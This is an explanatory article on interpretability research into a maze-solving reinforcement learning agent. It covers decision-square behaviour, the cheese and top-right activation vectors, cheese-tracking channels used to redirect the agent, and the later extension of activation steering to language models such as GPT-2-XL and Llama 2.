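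They also suspected that the mouse's priorities change as it moves through a maze. As they acknowledge, data from decision squares can't show this, because showing it requires comparing the mouse's choices at more than one place in the same maze. Suppose the policy favors the cheese at the decision square but favors turning back two steps later. The cheese is now two steps closer and the corner two steps farther away, so an agent with fixed values that discounts over time would have even more reason to continue toward the cheese. A reversal like this would be evidence of changing priorities.

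The team's plots of the policy's preferred direction at every square could reveal such reversals. In one maze, Turner and colleagues note that the mouse heads for the corner when it is only three squares north of the cheese. This would be a reversal only if the policy had favored the cheese from farther back on the same route.

### Whether other agents would behave this way

A reader of the April analysis argued that the network was too weak to be much evidence about more capable agents, which would look more like simple cheese-finders. The reader also asked whether a larger network could learn an explicit path-finding algorithm. Turner thought this very unlikely without a different architecture, because deep convolutional networks are poorly suited to search. Turner also disagreed that the network was weak, since it got the cheese in nearly every training run, as did a version with a quarter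 as many channels in each layer. Mini had also retrained networks with the same architecture and seen similar behavior.

The reader then proposed training DreamerV3, a reinforcement learning algorithm that learns a model of its environment, on the same task. The reader was willing to bet at even odds that it would get the cheese in more than 90% of test mazes, and put the chance of it exceeding 99% at about 20%. Turner expected DreamerV3 to learn faster but still fail to get the cheese in some test mazes. He would have been somewhat surprised by a success rate above 90% and very surprised by one above 99%. He also thought the result would matter little for applying shard theory to large language models. Neither ran the experiment during the discussion.

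Turner and the reader disagreed less about the training mazes. The reader predicted that placing the cheese in 25 random squares throughout the maze, instead of keeping it in one corner, would produce an agent that nearly always found it. Turner agreed that this might well make the agent pursue cheese more generally, but expected many smaller changes to training to change its behavior little. Even the network trained with cheese in a 15×15 region sometimes went to the corner.

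In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) tested whether a single set of values could describe other maze agents. They trained 108 agents to reach objects of particular colors and shapes in 8×8 mazes. Most of the agents trained on one object and then on another, and they often kept some preference for features of the first. The researchers then ran every agent 100 times on each of 276 pairs of objects, with both objects in the maze.

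For each agent, they gave every object a score and modeled the probability of choosing object A over object B as

1/(1 + e^(−(score of A − score of B)))

Brown and Young fitted the scores on three-quarters of the pairs and tested them on the rest. In 89.73% of the test pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often, so a fixed ranking described most of the agents' preferences. This favors a utility-like description, but Brown and Young averaged each preference over 100 runs and did not separate the results by distance. An agent could be strongly drawn to whichever object was closer in a given maze and still have a consistent ranking on average.

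## Using the decision square to measure the cheese vector

The regression and the maze edits relate a maze's contents to the mouse's behavior. The team also changed the numbers the network computes while it runs. They first did this with the cheese vector, and measured its effect at the decision square.

### How the cheese vector works

A network's activations are the numbers it computes between the picture and the move. The team chose a layer about halfway through the network. This layer has 128 channels, each a 16×16 grid, for a total of 32,768 activations.

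To get the cheese vector for a maze, the team ran the network on two pictures with the mouse on its starting square. One picture included the cheese, and the other was identical except that the cheese was missing. The vector is the first set of activations minus the second. At every later step in that maze, the network processes the current picture as usual up to the chosen layer, the program subtracts the vector, and the remaining layers compute the move from the altered numbers. If A(s, cheese) stands for the activations when the mouse is on square s, the altered activations are

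A(s, cheese) − [A(start, cheese) − A(start, no cheese)]

The network's parameters stay the same throughout, so this requires no retraining.

Turner and colleagues illustrate the calculation with an imaginary network that has only two activations. When the mouse is at the start, the activations are (1, 3) with cheese and (0, 2) without it, so the cheese vector is their difference, (1, 1). Later, when the mouse is in the top-right corner, the activations with cheese are (0, 0), and subtracting the cheese vector gives (−1, −1).

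At the starting square, subtracting the cheese vector gives exactly the activations of a maze without cheese, since (1, 3) − (1, 1) = (0, 2). But the team applied the same vector everywhere in the maze, and the cheese's contribution to the activations can change as the mouse moves. If the true no-cheese activations in the corner were (−1, 0), for example, the subtraction would not produce them.

The result is closer to trivial when the mouse is far from the cheese. Each activation at this layer depends on only part of the picture, and cheese in the middle affects about 10×10 of the 256 cells in a channel. The mouse's position can alter the cheese's contribution only through activations that depend on both. By a rough calculation, the subtraction should restore the no-cheese activations exactly if the mouse's starting and current squares are both more than about 15 rows or columns from the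 cheese. In most mazes at least one is closer, so distance doesn't fully explain why the method works.

The team also checked whether any disturbance of this size would have the same effect. Adding random numbers of similar magnitude made the policy somewhat incoherent, whereas subtracting the cheese vector left the mouse able to find its way to other places.

### What came first

The regression did not lead to the cheese vector. In a comment on the March post, Turner recalled that the vector was his first idea for interpreting the network and that he tried it in January 2023. Earlier work on "truth vectors" in language models had inspired it. The team published the vector and the first regression together in March, and the second regression on 20 April. Computing the vector takes only two pictures and a subtraction, so it doesn't use any of the regression's results.

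The behavioral analysis also gave the team the decision square as a place to measure changes to the network. In a corridor, the cheese and the corner often lie in the same direction, so a change in the mouse's preference between them might not alter its next move. At the decision square they require different moves, so the team could look at the probability of a single move there, as it had with the hand-edited mazes.

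The second contribution was a reason to look for goals inside the network. Mini and colleagues argue that the three features predict the mouse's behavior because the policy has several goals that depend on context, and they infer that the network "likely contains circuits" for those goals. The channels that track the cheese come next in the paper's argument, but Grietzer found the first of them while looking through the channels that the cheese vector changed.

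### The effect at the decision square

The team measured the vector's effect in the mazes with seeds 0 to 99. Subtracting it lowered the median probability of moving toward the cheese from 0.81 to 0.03. The probability of moving toward the top-right corner rose substantially, while the probability of any other move, such as turning back or staying put, changed little. The probability of moving toward the cheese noticeably increased in only one maze, seed 16, and by just 0.005. Many random mazes have no decision square, so the medians may come from fewer than 100 mazes, but the effect is so large that this hardly matters.

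Adding the vector instead of subtracting it had almost no effect. The team first supposed that the vector represented a general motivation to get cheese, in which case adding it should have made the mouse more eager. Grietzer suggested that the vector affects whether the network detects cheese at a particular place in the picture. Subtracting it would then hide the cheese, and adding it would do little because the network already detects the cheese well.

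If this explanation is right, a vector from one maze should work in another if the cheese is in the same place, even if the walls differ. The mazes with seeds 0 and 795 have cheese in the same position, and the vector from seed 0 made the mouse ignore the cheese in seed 795. The same vector had no effect in seed 3. Vectors often transferred when the cheese was within about two squares of its original position, both horizontally and vertically. That is roughly the precision to expect, because the layer represents the 25×25 game grid with 16×16 cells, each about 1.6 squares wide.

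The team also compared subtracting the vector with removing the cheese from the picture. The two produced nearly the same preferred moves at every square in seeds 0 and 12, but not in seed 7. Mini and colleagues mention a few such mazes, and conclude that hiding the cheese approximates the vector's effect well but doesn't fully account for it.

A reader of the March post suggested testing the subtraction at successive layers to find where the network begins to plan its moves. The reader reasoned that subtracting the cheese from the picture itself would trivially remove it, and that the method should keep working at later layers as long as they are still interpreting the picture. The layer where it stops working might be where planning begins. The write-ups report results for only one layer.

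Turner later tried the method on the fourteen other networks, which had trained with cheese in regions of different sizes. Before seeing the results, he gave an 80% probability that it would clearly work on at least seven of them. It worked on all except the network trained with cheese only in the corner square, which never goes out of its way for cheese and so had no cheese-seeking to remove, though the result for the 2×2 region was somewhat ambiguous because that network rarely pursues cheese.

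### The cheese-tracking channels

Channel 55, which Grietzer found, has positive values where the cheese is and negative values elsewhere. When he set the whole channel to zero, the mouse became slightly but reliably less drawn to cheese, with no other visible change. He and Turner then looked through all 128 channels and found eleven whose positive values moved with the cheese.

The team replaced these channels' activations with those from a different maze to test whether the channels affect the mouse's choice mainly by indicating where the cheese is. If the channels carried only the cheese's location, activations from a maze with cheese in the same place should leave the mouse's behavior unchanged, while activations from a maze with cheese elsewhere should often change it.

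Mini and colleagues ran this test at the decision squares of 200 mazes. The most probable move changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The gap is much too large to be due to chance, so the channels convey the cheese's location. The 11% means that they also convey something else that affects the decision.

An earlier version of the test gave much weaker results. It averaged the change in move probabilities over every free square in 30 mazes.

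| Channels replaced | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| Eleven cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| Eleven other channels, chosen at random | 0.60% | 0.54% |

Only the cheese-tracking channels were sensitive to where the cheese was, but the difference was small, and Turner had expected a larger one. The average includes many squares where the cheese's location barely affects the next move, so large changes at a few important squares can not show up in it. The two tests also use different statistics, so their percentages aren't directly comparable. Still, the contrast suggests why it helps to measure such changes at the decision square.

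A reader asked why the team described channel 55 as part of the agent's motivation to get cheese, when it might only encode where the cheese is. Turner replied that a motivation must be made of simpler computations, and that he would count a change in where the agent "thinks" the cheese is as a change to its cheese-seeking. The team added that different cheese-tracking channels seem to encourage the agent to pursue cheese under slightly different conditions. The swapping experiment doesn't settle which description is right, because changing either a belief about the cheese's location or a goal tied to that location would alter the agent's move.

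### Redirecting the mouse

If the rest of the network uses channel 55 to locate the cheese, a false signal in that channel should attract the mouse to a place without cheese. The team set a single activation in the channel to +5.5, well above its usual value of about 0.6 at the cheese, and the mouse often went to the corresponding part of the maze. It didn't always go there, just as it doesn't always go to real cheese.

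To measure how well this worked, Mini and colleagues removed the cheese from 100 mazes and targeted every free square in turn. Their score for a target t steps from the start is the geometric mean of the probabilities of the correct moves:

(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₜ)^(1/t)

The score corrects for the greater chance of straying on a long path. A score of 0.9 for a target 20 steps away corresponds to a probability of 0.9^20, or about 12%, of walking straight there.

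In 13×13 mazes, the average score was 0.647 when the team edited channel 55 alone and 0.695 when they edited all eleven channels, using a smaller value in each. Placing real cheese on the target square worked better than either edit, so the network probably has other ways of detecting and pursuing cheese that the team did not find.

The mouse was harder to redirect to squares far from the path between its starting square and the top-right corner. With edits to seven of the channels, the score fell from about 0.9 for squares on this path to below 0.3 for squares 25 steps away. At every distance, the score was still higher than with the unedited network.

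The redirection result is closer to the regression's second feature, the path distance from the decision square to the cheese, than to its strongest one. It also resembles the strongest result, that the mouse is less likely to get cheese far from the corner, but that result uses a different distance. A target's distance from the path to the corner is the number of steps from the point where the routes separate. If the cheese were on the target, this would also be its path distance from the decision square. In the nine-by-nine maze, the cheese at (7, 3) is eight steps from both the path to the corner and the decision square.

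Some less systematic observations match the strongest feature better. In the maze with seed 0, redirection worked reliably in the top half and less well in the bottom half. When asked about the largest mazes, Turner guessed, without measuring it, that editing about eleven activations would succeed about 50% of the time for the top-left corner and 14% for the bottom-right. In the swapping experiment, activations from a maze with cheese near the top-right corner could draw the mouse there, but with activations from a maze with cheese in the bottom right, the mouse usually still headed for the top right.

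The two sets of results agree, but the team did not derive the redirection method from the regression or use the coefficients to predict which squares would be hard to reach. The agreement makes it more plausible that location affects how strongly the network responds to a cheese signal, since the false signals show a similar pattern with no cheese in the maze.

### The top-right vector

The team found a second vector, which attracts the mouse to the corner. In January, Turner had failed to find vectors other than the one for cheese. He succeeded in March because Grietzer had noticed that the mouse is more inclined to go to the top right when the maze's top-right square is closer to the extreme corner of the grid. None of the regression's eleven features measures this distance.

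In *Maze-solving agents* (March 2023), Turner describes editing a maze to open a path to the extreme top-right corner. The top-right vector is the network's activations for the edited maze minus its activations for the original, with the mouse at the start and the cheese in the same place in both. Adding the vector at later steps made the mouse more likely to choose the route to the corner at decision squares. In seed 0, where the mouse normally settles well below the corner, it reached the corner. The effect was usually weaker in small mazes.

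Subtracting the top-right vector did not make the mouse avoid the top-right corner, and adding the cheese vector did not make it more attracted to the cheese. Turner could not explain either asymmetry. But when the team subtracted the cheese vector and added the top-right vector at the same time, the mouse ignored the cheese and was drawn more strongly to the corner.

### From mazes to language models

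Turner suspected early on that the method would work beyond mazes. The March post proposed that researchers could change important properties of a language model in a similar way. They would run the model on two prompts, one that elicits nice responses and one that doesn't, and add the difference in activations when the model runs later. In January 2023, Turner gave a 60% probability that such vectors could quickly change a language model's values. He lowered this to 35% on 4 March, after other vectors had failed in the maze network, and raised it to 65% five days later because of new results and related work.

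He and his collaborators published a version for the language model GPT-2-XL in May 2023 and one for Llama 2 in January 2024. The later method, contrastive activation addition, averages the differences over many pairs of examples instead of using a single pair.

In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared 23 methods on two small language models. No form of activation steering had a stronger effect than a well-written prompt without also causing more side effects, and simple difference vectors generally did worse than trained vectors. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) tested contrastive activation addition on four models. Only 37.5% of the chosen settings still worked on new data while keeping losses on three capability benchmarks within one percentage point, compared with 72.7% when the limit was three points.
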